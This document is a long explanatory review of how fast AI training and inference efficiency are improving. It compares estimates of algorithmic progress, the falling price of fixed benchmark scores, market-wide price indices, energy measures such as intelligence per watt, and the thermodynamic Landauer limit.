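A better way to divide the training budget between parameters and text also became more valuable with scale. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published a rule for this division. With ten times as much computation, their rule makes the model about 5.4 times as large but uses only 1.9 times as much text. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that both should grow equally, by a factor of about 3.2. Their rule is known as Chinchilla scaling, after the model they trained with it. The two rules give similar results at moderate scales, but at larger scales the older one leaves models increasingly short of text.

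Gundlach and colleagues calculated how much each change would improve training efficiency at 1.3×10²² FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model in 2023. Moving from the LSTM to a Transformer scaled by Kaplan's rule improves it by a factor of 352, and correcting the rule gives a further factor of 3.7. The remaining changes they count, including mixture-of-experts designs, give another factor of 2.6. These factors multiply to about 3,360, which falls short of the 22,000 by a factor of 6.5.

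Whether that is most of the gain depends on how you measure it. As a plain ratio, 3,360 is only 15% of 22,000. But gains from successive inventions multiply, so the paper compares logarithms, and on that scale it explains about 81% of the gain. By the same method, the two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of the 3,360.

These figures depend on extrapolating far beyond the scaling experiments. The largest Transformer in those experiments had 29 million parameters, and the largest LSTM about 20 million. At 40 training tokens per parameter, the largest run took roughly 2×10¹⁷ FLOP. The calculation for 2023 extends the curves to about 65,000 times that much compute.

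A small error in the slopes becomes a large error when the curves are extrapolated this far. When the authors changed the gap between the LSTM and Transformer exponents by 25% in either direction, while keeping the curves tied to the loss measured at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. The LSTM's slope is the less certain measurement, because researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and very little time doing the same for LSTMs. Better settings for the LSTM at each size could shrink the gap.

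The result also depends on which method's computation C stands for, which makes little difference in small experiments but a great deal at large scale. If C is the new method's budget, the same algebra gives a gain of (a/b)^(1/α) · C^(β/α−1). With the published curves for the LSTM and the older Transformer, an LSTM would need about 1,400 times the 2023 budget to match a Transformer trained with that budget, which is close to the paper's figure of 1,300 for the two scale-dependent changes. But a developer who had trained an LSTM with the 2023 budget would reduce the computation needed for the same result by a factor of only about 230 by switching to the Transformer.

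The total could also be too low. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two studies in which the benefit of mixture-of-experts designs grew with computation. One estimated a 7-fold gain at 10²² FLOP and the other a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰ FLOP, while Gundlach and colleagues used a fixed factor of 2. The two estimates differ widely, but using either would increase the scale-dependent share.

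### Progress compared with what?

When gains depend on scale, the measured rate of progress depends on the method chosen as the reference. Suppose developers adopt a new method with β = 0.06, never improve it, and increase their computation by 4.1 times a year, the historical trend for notable models. Their gain over an old method with α = 0.05 grows by about 33% a year (a factor of 4.1^0.2), but there is no measured progress if the new method is the reference, because the gain is then always 1.

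Gundlach and colleagues give a similar example with real designs. A series of ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers shows an efficiency gain over the LSTM that grows by about 63% a year, but a constant twofold gain over an ordinary Transformer. A forecaster who extends the first trend would predict steady algorithmic progress even if researchers had stopped inventing new algorithms.

Someone with a fixed amount of computation misses most of the apparent progress. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that efficiency at 10¹⁶ FLOP has risen about 20-fold since 2012, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law would give in ten years. Forethought used fits from an earlier version of their paper to estimate the gains from 2017 to 2025. Along the historical path of growing computation, efficiency rose 21,400-fold, doubling about every 7 months. With computation held at 10¹⁸ FLOP, it rose 155-fold,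 doubling about every 13 months. Nearly all of the 155-fold gain came from replacing the LSTM.

The distinction matters to economists who want to predict how fast AI would improve if AI systems took over the research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes the usual model, in which capability is A × T, where A is the quality of algorithms and T is the amount of training computation. Doubling A then doubles capability even if T stays the same. The paper contrasts this with an extreme case in which capability is min(A, T) × T. If A and T are both 100, doubling A alone does not change capability, because there is too little computation to make use of the better algorithms. Doubling both quadruples capability.

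Experiments by Gundlach and colleagues show that a single multiplier fails to describe the change from LSTMs to Transformers at small scale. The researchers consider the evidence against the usual model conclusive, but that is too strong for the largest models, since they trained none anywhere near that size. However, nobody has produced comparable evidence that a single multiplier works at large scale.

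### The part played by better data

Gundlach and colleagues trained all their models on the same text and compared how well they predicted it, so their experiment could not detect gains from better training text. Comparing how well models predict different texts would not help much either, because some texts are easier to predict, regardless of what a model learns from them.

Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that large changes in training text explain most of the progress attributed to algorithms. Anson Ho sets out the argument in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an opinion piece for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. Developers used to train on web pages with little cleaning. Now they filter heavily and add text written by other models to teach the skills they want. They also spend billions of dollars on data.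 Millidge sees signs that algorithms have started to contribute more, including new optimisers and the success of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. He still gives data part of the credit for reinforcement learning, since it only works once a model is good enough to succeed sometimes.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested this directly by training new models on combinations of published training recipes and public text collections, chosen to represent the years from 2019 to 2025. The oldest pair was the GPT-2 recipe with OpenWebText, a collection of pages that Reddit users had recommended. The newest was the recipe for OLMo 2, an open model, with UltraFineWeb, a collection of useful pages that a program had selected from a much larger crawl of the web. Because the models were trained on different text,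 Patel and Han compared their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks instead of their loss.

With 10¹⁹ FLOP, switching from the oldest text to the newest gave a 12.0-fold gain, compared with 3.7-fold for switching from the oldest recipe to the newest. But The Pile, which includes scientific papers, patents and computer code, did worse than the older OpenWebText, probably because the benchmarks test little of what that extra material teaches.

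Patel and Han conclude that the two kinds of improvement are mostly independent, because adding a separate effect for each explains 88% of the variation in scores. Their own figures suggest more overlap. If the separate gains of 12.0 and 3.7 times were independent, together they would give a gain of 44 times, but the measured joint gain was 1.57 times a year, or only about 15 times over six years. The 88% is weak evidence that the gains multiply, because it comes from single training runs at a smaller budget.

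Several things may inflate the share of the saving credited to better data. Small models can store little of their training text, so careful selection helps them more than it helps large ones. Strict filtering also shrinks the supply of text, so a large model has to be trained on the same pages many times. Forethought cites a study in which the benefit of filtering fell as computation grew, until using all the data worked best. The Transformer's benefit, by contrast, grows with scale. Patel and Han also note that many design improvements matter mainly because they keep very large training runs stable and fast enough to finish, a benefit that doesn't show up in tests with small models.

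Ho observes in a piece for Epoch AI that models have recently become more capable without much growth in training computation. Better training text may explain this, but designs whose advantage grows with scale cannot, because they give no extra help when the scale stays the same.

### Why current estimates disagree

Estimates based on recent models usually start from benchmark scores, so they include gains from better data as well as better algorithms. Models soon reach the top of any one benchmark, so Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale of capability. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score about 50% on it, and the expected score rises along an S-shaped curve as capability increases relative to difficulty.

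On this scale, capability C (no longer computation) depends on training computation F as

C = k log F + b

A better method has a higher b, while k measures how much capability rises with computation. Three generations of Meta's Llama models give an estimate of k, because the models within each generation share a recipe but differ in size. Their average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the computation needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

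The estimate of k is based on only four models per generation. The first two generations give yearly gains of about 5 and 4, but the third gives 20, because capability in that generation rose less with computation and the formula counts the difference as better methods. The full range is from 1, meaning no progress, to 50. The authors also assume that k never changes, which they say they had too little data to test. This assumption rules out the scale-dependent gains that Gundlach and colleagues found.

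MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives the highest recent estimate. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. The paper takes a capability that some model already has and tracks how little training computation later models needed to reach it. For models from 2023 to 2025, including post-training, the computation needed fell by a factor of 16 to 60 per year. Ho reports that the author's overall guess was a factor of 20 per year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

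This approach draws a line through the few models that were most efficient when they came out, so a chance difference between two releases can sharply change its slope. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training computation. If that fivefold saving were repeated every month, the computation needed would fall by a factor of 5¹², or about 240 million, in a year.

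Matching an earlier model can also take less computation than training the first one, for reasons that have little to do with better training methods. In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the abilities of an earlier model, BERT, with 3% of its training computation. That 3% excludes the computation used to train BERT, which DistilBERT depended on. Ho, Denain and colleagues excluded distilled models for this reason, which may explain part of the gap between their estimate and MIRI's.

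Any estimate based on models that developers chose to build has a further problem. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that developers choose the size of a training run partly based on how good their methods are. If the developers with the best methods also use the most data, some of the improvement from better methods looks like an effect of the data, and a fitted curve understates algorithmic progress. If developers with good methods can outperform others with less data, the curve overstates it.

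In one of Whitfill's simulations, the true rate of progress was 45% a year. A moderate positive correlation between method and data lowered the estimate to 16.5%, and an equally strong negative one raised it to 93%. He suspects that the 2024 estimate by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues is too high. Controlled experiments put the exponent for data at about 0.37, but their fit gave about 0.04. The rate of progress in using data is inversely proportional to that exponent, so their estimate of this rate might be nine times too high.

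If a ninefold error in the rate applied to the whole estimate, the computation needed would halve every six years instead of every eight months. However, Whitfill calls the ninefold figure a first pass because the studies differ in many other ways. Ho and colleagues attribute the difference in exponents to the sizes of the models in their data. The argument shows that their interval of 5 to 14 months is too narrow, but it does not establish a better central estimate.

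The table gives each yearly gain as the factor by which the training computation needed for the same result falls.

| Estimate | Basis | Yearly gain | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Loss of published models, 2012–2023 | about 3 | 1.5–64, after a later update |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Small experiments extrapolated to 2023, without better data | 2.1 | about 1.8–2.6, from changing the exponent gap by 25% |
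| Patel and Han | Small experiments with recipes and text from 2019–2025 | 1.57 | 1.49–1.65 |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Benchmark scores, without distilled models | about 6 | 1–50 |
| MIRI | Catching up with earlier models, 2023–2025 | 16–60 | 2–200, around an overall guess of 20 |

The experiments, in which researchers choose the computation themselves and so avoid Whitfill's problem, have narrow ranges. But those ranges cover only part of the uncertainty. Patel and Han's range describes variation within their tests of small models, and the range for Gundlach and colleagues comes from changing a single assumption. The ranges are wide in studies of models that people actually use, where nobody controls what changes from one model to the next.

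Agreement between central estimates is also weak evidence that they are right. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that the match between three estimates, with halving times of 8, 6 and 7½ months, is a coincidence. Two of them concern training and the third the falling cost of inference.

Ho, who led both the 2024 study and the *Rosetta Stone* paper, now guesses that the training computation needed for a given capability falls about tenfold each year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50 times. This estimate includes gains from better data and post-training, and he doubts that algorithms alone could account for such a rate. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a tenfold gain each year would make the later model's methods about a million times more efficient, and the two designs look too similar for a difference that large.

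## How fast is the price of a fixed level of ability falling?

Users of AI models notice efficiency gains mostly as lower prices for answers of the same quality. Researchers track these prices by choosing a benchmark score and finding the cheapest model that reaches it at each date.

### Building a price series

Epoch AI starts, for example, with the 33% that it assigns to the original GPT-4 on GPQA Diamond, the set of hard science questions. It goes through later models in order of release and keeps each one that reaches 33% at a lower price than every earlier model that did so. GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023, GPT-4 Turbo $15 that November, Claude 3 Haiku $0.50 in March 2024 and Phi 4, a small model from Microsoft, $0.12 in December 2024. A straight line through the logarithms of the prices gives the yearly rate of decline, which here is a factor of 40. (The first and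 last prices alone give about 27.)

Across six benchmarks and many target scores, yearly price declines ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold, with a median of 50-fold. The steepest trends cover very short periods. The price of matching GPT-4o's score on GPQA Diamond shows a trend of almost 900-fold a year, but this is based on only four prices over seven months. In that time, the price fell about 62-fold, from $7.50 to $0.12, and the yearly figure assumes that the same pace would have continued for another five months.

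These are prices per token, but a user pays for all the tokens a task takes. Suppose an old model costs $10 per million tokens and solves a problem in 5,000 tokens, which comes to 5 cents. A new model costs $1 per million tokens but uses 100,000 tokens of reasoning on the same problem, which comes to 10 cents. The task costs twice as much even though the price per token fell tenfold, because the new model uses twenty times as many tokens.

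Epoch AI left reasoning models out of its per-token series for this reason. It also checked six trends for which it could estimate the full cost of running the benchmark, and found broadly similar declines. In the trend where the two measures differed most, the full cost fell 200-fold a year and the price per token fell 400-fold.

### The cost of a whole task

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, included reasoning models by pricing whole benchmark runs. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used by the lowest price on offer, which they took from archived web pages dating from April 2024 to November 2025. They then fitted the equation

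log(cost of run) = β₀ + β₁ · logit(s) + β₂ · t

where s is the score, t is the date in years, and logit(s) = ln(s ÷ (1 − s)), which stretches out differences near 0% and 100%. The coefficient β₂ is the yearly change in log cost at a given score. If it is −2, for example, the cost falls by a factor of e², or about 7.4, each year.

The cost of reaching a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and mock AIME mathematics problems. The rate looked similar on SWE-bench Verified, a software benchmark, but that estimate used only 21 prices from 19 models. All three estimates are for models that were on the Pareto frontier of cost and score at release. Across all models, the rate was almost a factor of two lower, so a buyer who rarely switches models can expect a smaller saving.

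Luke Emberson and David Roodman also priced whole tasks in a September 2026 report for Epoch AI. According to a press account, Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, they found that the cost of achieving a given score had fallen by about 47% per quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. The cost fell by 39–43% per quarter on chess and other game puzzles and by 50–52% on mathematics.

The pace also depends on how recently a model first reached the score. Emberson and Roodman found an average decline of 66% per quarter just after a score was first reached and 32% per quarter two years later, equivalent to 75-fold and less than 5-fold over a full year. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar contrast on GPQA Diamond, with costs falling 31-fold a year in the highest band of scores and 1.7-fold in the lowest. Much of the disagreement between published rates may therefore come from the choice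 of scores, since a study that concentrates on recent records will find a faster decline than one that follows an old, easy target.

### From price to efficiency

A provider's price is its cost plus a margin, and the cost depends on hardware prices as well as the amount of computation. If a model costs $2 per million tokens to run and sells for $10 because it has no rival, a new competitor might push the price down to $2.50, a fourfold drop with no gain in efficiency. A company that sells below cost to win customers can also make its model look more efficient than it is. Efficiency can also improve without a change in price, as when a provider halves the computation it uses but charges the same.

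Competition could explain why prices fall fastest at newly reached scores, since the first company to reach a score can charge extra until others catch up. Pplware notes that Emberson and Roodman did not test this explanation. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all cut or froze their token prices within the same six weeks. That timing suggests rivalry at least as much as it suggests three simultaneous technical advances.

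To separate efficiency from profit margins, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Many companies can offer the same open-weight model, so none can charge much more than the cost of running it. The researchers divided the price trend for these models by the decline in hardware prices. This left a factor of about 3 per year, which they attribute to algorithmic progress.

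That factor is a residual, so it includes more than better algorithms in the narrow sense. The researchers include better training data and distillation, which makes answers cheaper partly by relying on computation already used for a larger model. The residual would also include software that keeps chips busier. Profit margins may have changed too. The venture capital firm a16z lists thinner margins, caused by competition to host open models, among the reasons for falling prices. A threefold yearly gain is therefore a reasonable estimate of all technical progress outside hardware, but probably too high for algorithms alone.

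### Cheaper levels, more expensive records

While the cost of a fixed score fell, the cost of running the best available models rose 3- to 18-fold a year, according to Gundlach and colleagues. Both can happen at once. Suppose the best model scores 50% this year and costs $100 to test. Next year another model scores 50% for $10, a tenfold drop, while the new best model scores 70% and costs $300, three times as much as the previous best.

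The researchers also estimated how fast scores rise when spending stays the same, by comparing the trend in scores over time with and without an adjustment for cost. On GPQA Diamond, the adjustment roughly halved the estimated rate of progress. It made much less difference on the mathematics and software benchmarks, possibly because reinforcement learning had improved those skills without directly raising the cost of using the models.

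OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to get a record score with o3 at a high setting on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that require working out a rule from a few examples. If a later model matched that score for $3 per task, the cost would have fallen a thousandfold. To count this as a gain in efficiency, a tester would need to know that both models had faced equally hard puzzles, with the same number of attempts and the same help from a harness. The cost per task also excludes work paid for before the test, such as training a model on thousands of similar puzzles. A tester can't continue the series with ARC-AGI-2, the harder successor, because the same percentage on harder puzzles is a different result.

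The best models may still be cheap compared with people, even as they cost more to run. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, measures how long a task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on the time the task takes a person. An analysis from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, estimates that running current models on tasks of that length costs roughly 3% of what a person would cost, and finds that this share has not risen as models improved. On this view, costs per task have gone up because models now do longer tasks. If the 3% refers to a single attempt, the cost per success is closer to 6%, because half of attempts fail. That excludes the cost of checking the work.

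### An index for the whole market

The studies so far follow the cheapest or most efficient models, but a statistics agency measuring inflation needs an index that covers the whole market. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) compares two ways to build one.

A matched-model index follows the price of each model from month to month. Suppose model A costs $10 all year, and model B, which is much more capable, enters the market in June, also at $10. Neither price changes, so the index shows no decline, although buyers now get more for their money. A hedonic index allows for this by estimating how much buyers pay for quality. Zhu fits the equation

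log p = α + βθ + δ

where p is the price per token, θ is the model's capability and δ is a separate number for each month. The changes in δ give the change in price at constant capability. Zhu estimated θ from 4,605 benchmark scores for 782 models.

From January 2025 to July 2026, the matched-model index fell 7% a year, and the hedonic index fell about 40% a year, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. The average log price of the models on sale rose by 0.07 a year. Adjusting for their improved capability subtracts 0.58, leaving a net decline of 0.51 a year, which is a price fall of about 40% (e^−0.51 ≈ 0.60).

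The measured rate of decline depends heavily on the period. In the central estimate, all of the decline took place in 2025, when cheap new models such as GPT-5 nano entered the market. The estimate for January to July 2026 is a rise of 0.05 in logs, but the interval from −0.19 to +0.28 is too wide to establish whether the index rose or fell.

Zhu found no clear decline in the price per completed task, but could hardly have detected one with these data. The token counts came from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, which Zhu applied to all earlier months. They also covered only 14 of the 87 models on the cost frontier in Emberson and Roodman's data. The result therefore does not contradict the 13-fold estimate.

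| Estimate | What it prices | Period | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Tokens from the cheapest model at a given score, without reasoning models | Up to early 2025 | 9–900-fold, median 50 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Benchmark runs with models on the Pareto frontier | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5–10-fold |
| Emberson and Roodman | Test questions answered by the cheapest model at a given score | 2023 to 2026 | 13-fold |
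| Zhu | Tokens from all models on sale, adjusted for capability | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7-fold (1.1–2.4) |

Zhu averaged prices over the whole market, but that explains only part of the gap. When he followed the cheapest model above a fixed capability, the price per token still fell only 1.6-fold a year for the median capability of January 2025, and 2.3-fold for the top quarter. His period includes the flat months of 2026 but not the steep declines of 2023 and 2024. Newer models may also need fewer tokens to reach an old score, which lowers the cost of a task but not the price of a token. Developers may also have trained small models specifically for popular benchmarks. Such a model can match an older one on GPQA Diamond while remaining weaker overall, and it would score lower on Zhu's scale, which combines 64 benchmarks.

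The 5- to 13-fold estimates are therefore the better guide for someone whose work resembles these benchmarks and who keeps switching to the cheapest suitable model, but they don't reliably show how fast AI in general is becoming cheaper.

### Why the scale of the score matters

Zhu's index is sensitive to the distances between models on the capability scale. Six of the ten benchmarks that anchor the scale showed signs that models might have seen the questions in training. Leaving these six out barely changed the ranking of the models (the rank correlation was 0.998), but it changed the estimated distances between them. Under one standard correction for measurement error, the yearly decline in log price then dropped from 0.75 to 0.35.

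The cost of reaching a fixed score does not depend on how the score is expressed. The same models reach a target at the same cost whether it is written as 90% accuracy or one error in ten. The choice of scale does matter when measuring how far a cheap model is behind the best one. *A Framework for Evaluating Agentic Skills at Scale* (2026) compared models that received written instructions for each task. The open model GLM 5.1 scored 91.1 at $0.89 per task, and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 scored 92.7 at $3.26. GLM 5.1 was only 1.6 points behind, but it lost 22% more points than Opus 4.8 (8.9 compared with 7.3), which could matter to someone for whom every error is expensive.

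In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) work out how such gaps change in the long run. They compare a developer whose training budget stays constant with one whose budget grows exponentially. Both benefit from better hardware and algorithms, so the first developer's effective computation grows as aᵗ and the second's as bᵗ, with b larger than a. If the score has an upper limit, such as 100%, both developers eventually approach it and the gap between them shrinks to zero.

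Measuring the same performance by error rate can reverse the result. Suppose the cheap model's error rate falls from 10% to 1% while the best model's falls from 1% to 0.01%. The gap in accuracy shrinks from 9 percentage points to 0.99, but the cheap model goes from making 10 times as many errors as the best model to making 100 times as many.

To connect errors with computation, Fogelson and colleagues assume that a model answers correctly only if it gets each of T tokens right, and that the chance of success on each token is independent of the others. If the reducible loss per token is AC^−α, where C is effective training computation, accuracy is e^(−TAC^−α). For small error rates ε, this gives

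log(1/ε) ≈ α log C − log(AT)

Each tenfold increase in computation therefore cuts the error rate by the same factor, and on this scale the developer with the growing budget pulls ahead without limit. With a typical value of α, halving the error rate takes about 90 times as much training computation. The independence assumption is strong, since an agent can often notice and correct a mistake.

The gap between two developers' scores can close even if the score has no upper limit, as long as the score grows slowly enough with computation, C. For scores that grow smoothly, the threshold is log log C. The logarithms of the two developers' computation grow roughly as t log a and t log b, so their ratio approaches log b ÷ log a. Taking the logarithm again turns this constant ratio into a constant difference. If a score grows more slowly than log log C, the difference shrinks to zero.

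Fogelson and colleagues illustrate the choice of scale with two software engineers. One checks an AI model's code every few hours and wants each piece to be correct, so a better model stops helping once 100% of the pieces are correct. The other wants to hand over ever longer tasks at an acceptable error rate, and can keep benefiting from larger models. The first engineer will eventually have little reason to pay for the most expensive model, but the mathematics doesn't determine when, and the gap between models on a bounded score can widen before it closes.

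## How are chips, brains and other substrates compared?

The price of an answer depends on a company's pricing decisions as well as on the machine that produces it. Testers therefore compare machines by giving them the same task, checking that they reach the same result, and measuring the energy and time each one uses. A watt, the unit of power, is one joule of energy per second, so a 100-watt machine uses 1,000 joules in ten seconds.

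The result of a comparison can depend on whether it counts the energy used for idling and training. A home computer that idles at 20 W all day uses about 1.7 million joules, while 100 answers at 500 joules each add only 50,000. A training run of 10¹⁰ joules adds 10 joules per answer when spread over a billion answers, but 10,000 joules when spread over a million.

### Intelligence per watt

Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligence per Watt*, asked how much of the work of data centres could move to personal computers. The team, most of it at Stanford University, proposed the measure

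intelligence per watt = average accuracy ÷ average power while answering

Saad-Falcon and colleagues use accuracy as a stand-in for intelligence, and acknowledge in a summary that it is an imperfect one. They tested more than 20 open models that use at most 20 billion parameters per token, including versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS. The chips ranged from Apple's M4 Max, found in desktop computers, to NVIDIA's B200, built for data centres.

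The questions were 500,000 real ChatGPT prompts, 500,000 reasoning problems and about 38,500 multiple-choice questions. Most of the ChatGPT prompts have no single right answer, so a language model compared each reply with one from the much larger Qwen3-235B, and a win or a tie counted as correct. The power measurements included only the AI chip, or the graphics part of Apple's chip.

To measure progress, the researchers paired each year's best local model with a leading local chip. The power in the last column of the table is calculated from the other figures.

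| Year | Model and chip | Accuracy | Accuracy per watt | Implied power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Mixtral 8x7B on NVIDIA Quadro RTX 6000 | 23.2% | 0.00079 | 293 W |
| 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B on NVIDIA RTX 6000 Ada | 48.7% | 0.00180 | 271 W |
| 2025 | GPT-OSS-120B on Apple M4 Max | 71.3% | 0.00418 | 171 W |

Intelligence per watt rose 5.3-fold in two years. Saad-Falcon and colleagues attribute a factor of 3.1 to models and 1.7 to hardware. The first factor is the ratio of the accuracies, and the second is the ratio of the power figures. But the choice of model also affects power, and the choice of chip also affects accuracy, so these ratios don't fully separate the two contributions. For example, GPT-OSS-120B takes up about 60 gigabytes even when compressed to four bits per parameter, so it would not fit in the 2023 card's 24 gigabytes of memory. Some of the gain credited to the model therefore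 depended on the newer machine's larger memory.

The measure also doesn't compare systems at the same result, so a system can score well by using very little power to give bad answers. On one of the multiple-choice tests, which has ten options per question, a one-watt chip that guessed at random would get 10% right and score 0.1 per watt, about 24 times the 2025 figure.

The study's best-known result, that local models can handle 88.7% of the queries, counts a query as handled if any of the local models answered it correctly. The best single model answered 71.3% correctly.

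### Power or energy?

Accuracy per watt doesn't account for how long the work takes. Suppose two systems are equally accurate, but one draws 10 W for 100 seconds per answer and the other draws 100 W for 2 seconds. The first has ten times the accuracy per watt, but it uses 1,000 joules per answer while the second uses 200.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues also report accuracy per joule, which avoids this problem. It rose 18-fold, with models contributing a factor of 3.1 and hardware a factor of 5.9, although their graph of this trend covers only 16 months. Newer chips draw less power and finish sooner, so hardware accounts for more of the gain in accuracy per joule than of the gain in accuracy per watt.

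Some of their measurements show how much the choice matters. Each pair in this table ran the same model.

| Model | System | Accuracy | Power | Time per task | Energy per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | iPhone 16 Pro | 38.0% | 9.5 W | 36.8 s | 350 J |
| Qwen3-4B | NVIDIA RTX 6000 Ada | 44.5% | 220 W | 2.5 s | 550 J |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | Apple M4 Max | 37.5% | 295 W | 22.3 s | 6,580 J |
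| MiniMax-M2.5 | Eight NVIDIA H100s | 39.7% | 1,151 W | 2.0 s | 2,300 J |

From these figures, the phone is about 20 times better than the workstation card per watt but only 1.3 times better per joule, and it is less accurate. The paper gives the phone's advantage per watt as about seven times, which does not match the accuracy and power in its table. With MiniMax-M2.5, the Apple machine is 3.7 times better per watt, but the H100s are 3 times better per joule.

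Data centres also save energy by answering many users at once, which is called batching. When Saad-Falcon and colleagues raised the number of queries a B200 handled together from 1 to 64, its power rose from 255 W to 883 W, but the energy per query for one model fell from 6,449 to 548 joules. The chip therefore became 3.5 times worse per watt but 12 times better per joule. A personal computer with one user can rarely batch queries, so comparing one query at a time favours the personal computer and understates how efficient the data centre can be.

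Power still matters where heat or supply is limited, as in a phone, but only as a maximum to stay under. Once a phone stays cool enough to hold, halving its power again doesn't help if the answer then takes four times as long.

One of the study's headline results, that the B200 was 1.4 times better per watt than the M4 Max with the same Qwen3 models, is doubtful for a different reason. The reported accuracy and per-watt figures imply that the M4 Max drew about 350 W with the largest of these models and the B200 about 250 W. But the researchers also describe their machines as drawing between 145 W and 1,000 W, and the 145 W can only belong to the M4 Max, because every other desktop or data-centre chip they list is rated at 295 W or more. If the M4 Max drew 145 W, it would be ahead per watt. The researchers warn of 10–15% errors in software power readings, but errors of that size are much too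 small to explain the difference.

A simulated system sent easy queries to small models on M4 Max machines and the rest to Qwen3-235B in a data centre. When its router chose correctly 80% of the time, the system used 64% less energy than sending every query to the large model. Most of the saving came from using smaller models, not from the choice of chip.

### The Landauer limit

Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing information, which ordinary computers do constantly. Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, proposed the limit in 1961.

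Suppose a memory cell holds a 0 or a 1 with equal probability. Its entropy, which measures how many states it might be in, is k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38×10⁻²³ joules per kelvin). Erasing the cell sets it to 0 whatever it held before. It can then be in only one state, so its entropy is zero.

By the second law of thermodynamics, total entropy can't fall. The surroundings must therefore gain at least k ln 2. An amount of heat Q raises the entropy of surroundings at temperature T by Q/T, so Q/T ≥ k ln 2, or

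Q ≥ kT ln 2

Landauer's limit, the minimum heat released by erasing one bit, is about 2.9×10⁻²¹ joules at 300 kelvin, the temperature of a warm room. Physicists first measured heat this small from a single erasure in 2012, and the results agreed with the theory. Some philosophers of physics still dispute the usual derivations, but most physicists accept the limit.

The limit applies to steps that lose information. A NOT gate turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, so its input can always be recovered from its output. An AND gate gives 0 for three of its four possible inputs, so an output of 0 doesn't determine the input. A computer that kept enough information to run every step backwards could in principle use less than kT ln 2 per operation. Erasing a bit in a finite time takes energy beyond the limit, and the extra grows as the time shrinks.

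The limit applies to each bit erased, so it gives a minimum energy for an arithmetic operation, or for answering a question, only if we know how many bits the task has to erase. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) tried to estimate a practical limit for CMOS, the transistor technology in almost all current processors. They considered a simple operation on four-bit numbers and added up the energy needed to switch transistors, charge the wires between them and make up for leaking current.

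The central estimate is 4.7×10¹⁵ operations per joule, about 200 times better than the chips of 2023. Each operation would then take about 2×10⁻¹⁶ joules, some 74,000 times the Landauer limit for one bit (kT ln 2). The gap is this large partly because a single operation switches somewhere between 30 and 3,000 transistors, and each transistor must hold far more energy than that limit to work reliably. The wires also use energy.

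The energy efficiency of graphics chips has doubled about every 2.7 years, so a 200-fold gain would take about 21 years at that pace. But the estimate is rough, with a range for transistor switching alone of 3.3×10¹⁴ to 1.1×10¹⁸ operations per joule, and it excludes reversible designs.

### Bits per joule

*Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025) builds on Landauer's principle to relate an intelligent system's task performance to its power use. In *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, Takahashi and Hayashi (2026) use energy instead of power and replace task scores with two amounts of information, one for learning about the world and one for acting on it.

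They call the learning measure thermodynamic epiplexity per joule:

I(W′; Z | W) ÷ E

Z is the hidden structure of the environment, W and W′ are the agent's internal state before and after learning, and E is the energy used. The top of the fraction is the number of bits about Z that W′ holds and W did not. Suppose a robot is in one of eight equally likely mazes. If it explores until it knows which one, it gains three bits, since 2³ is 8. If that takes 60 joules, it learns 0.05 bits per joule.

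The measure for action is empowerment per joule. Empowerment is how much information an agent can send, through its actions, to its own later observations. A robot that can reliably put itself in any of 16 distinguishable positions has four bits of empowerment. If moving takes 100 joules, that is 0.04 bits per joule. If the robot also uses 500 joules to stay switched on during the attempt, the figure falls to about 0.007. Takahashi and Hayashi recommend counting the total energy by default and reporting the idle energy separately.

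For learning, Landauer's limit gives a ceiling of about 3.5×10²⁰ bits per joule at room temperature, but only for an agent that keeps reusing the same memory. Takahashi and Hayashi prove that this condition matters by constructing an agent that starts with a blank memory and copies the hidden structure into it with reversible steps. If the agent works slowly enough, it can give off arbitrarily little heat, so its bits per joule have no upper limit. The energy is instead spent on preparing the blank memory, so a fair measurement must include that preparation. It should also report bits per second, since the copying takes ever longer as the heat shrinks.

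Their reporting rules follow from cases like these. Testers should state which energy flows they count, whether the system stored energy or delivered useful work, and what the idle baseline is. They should also give the episode length, the precision of the observations, the time taken and how they estimated the information.

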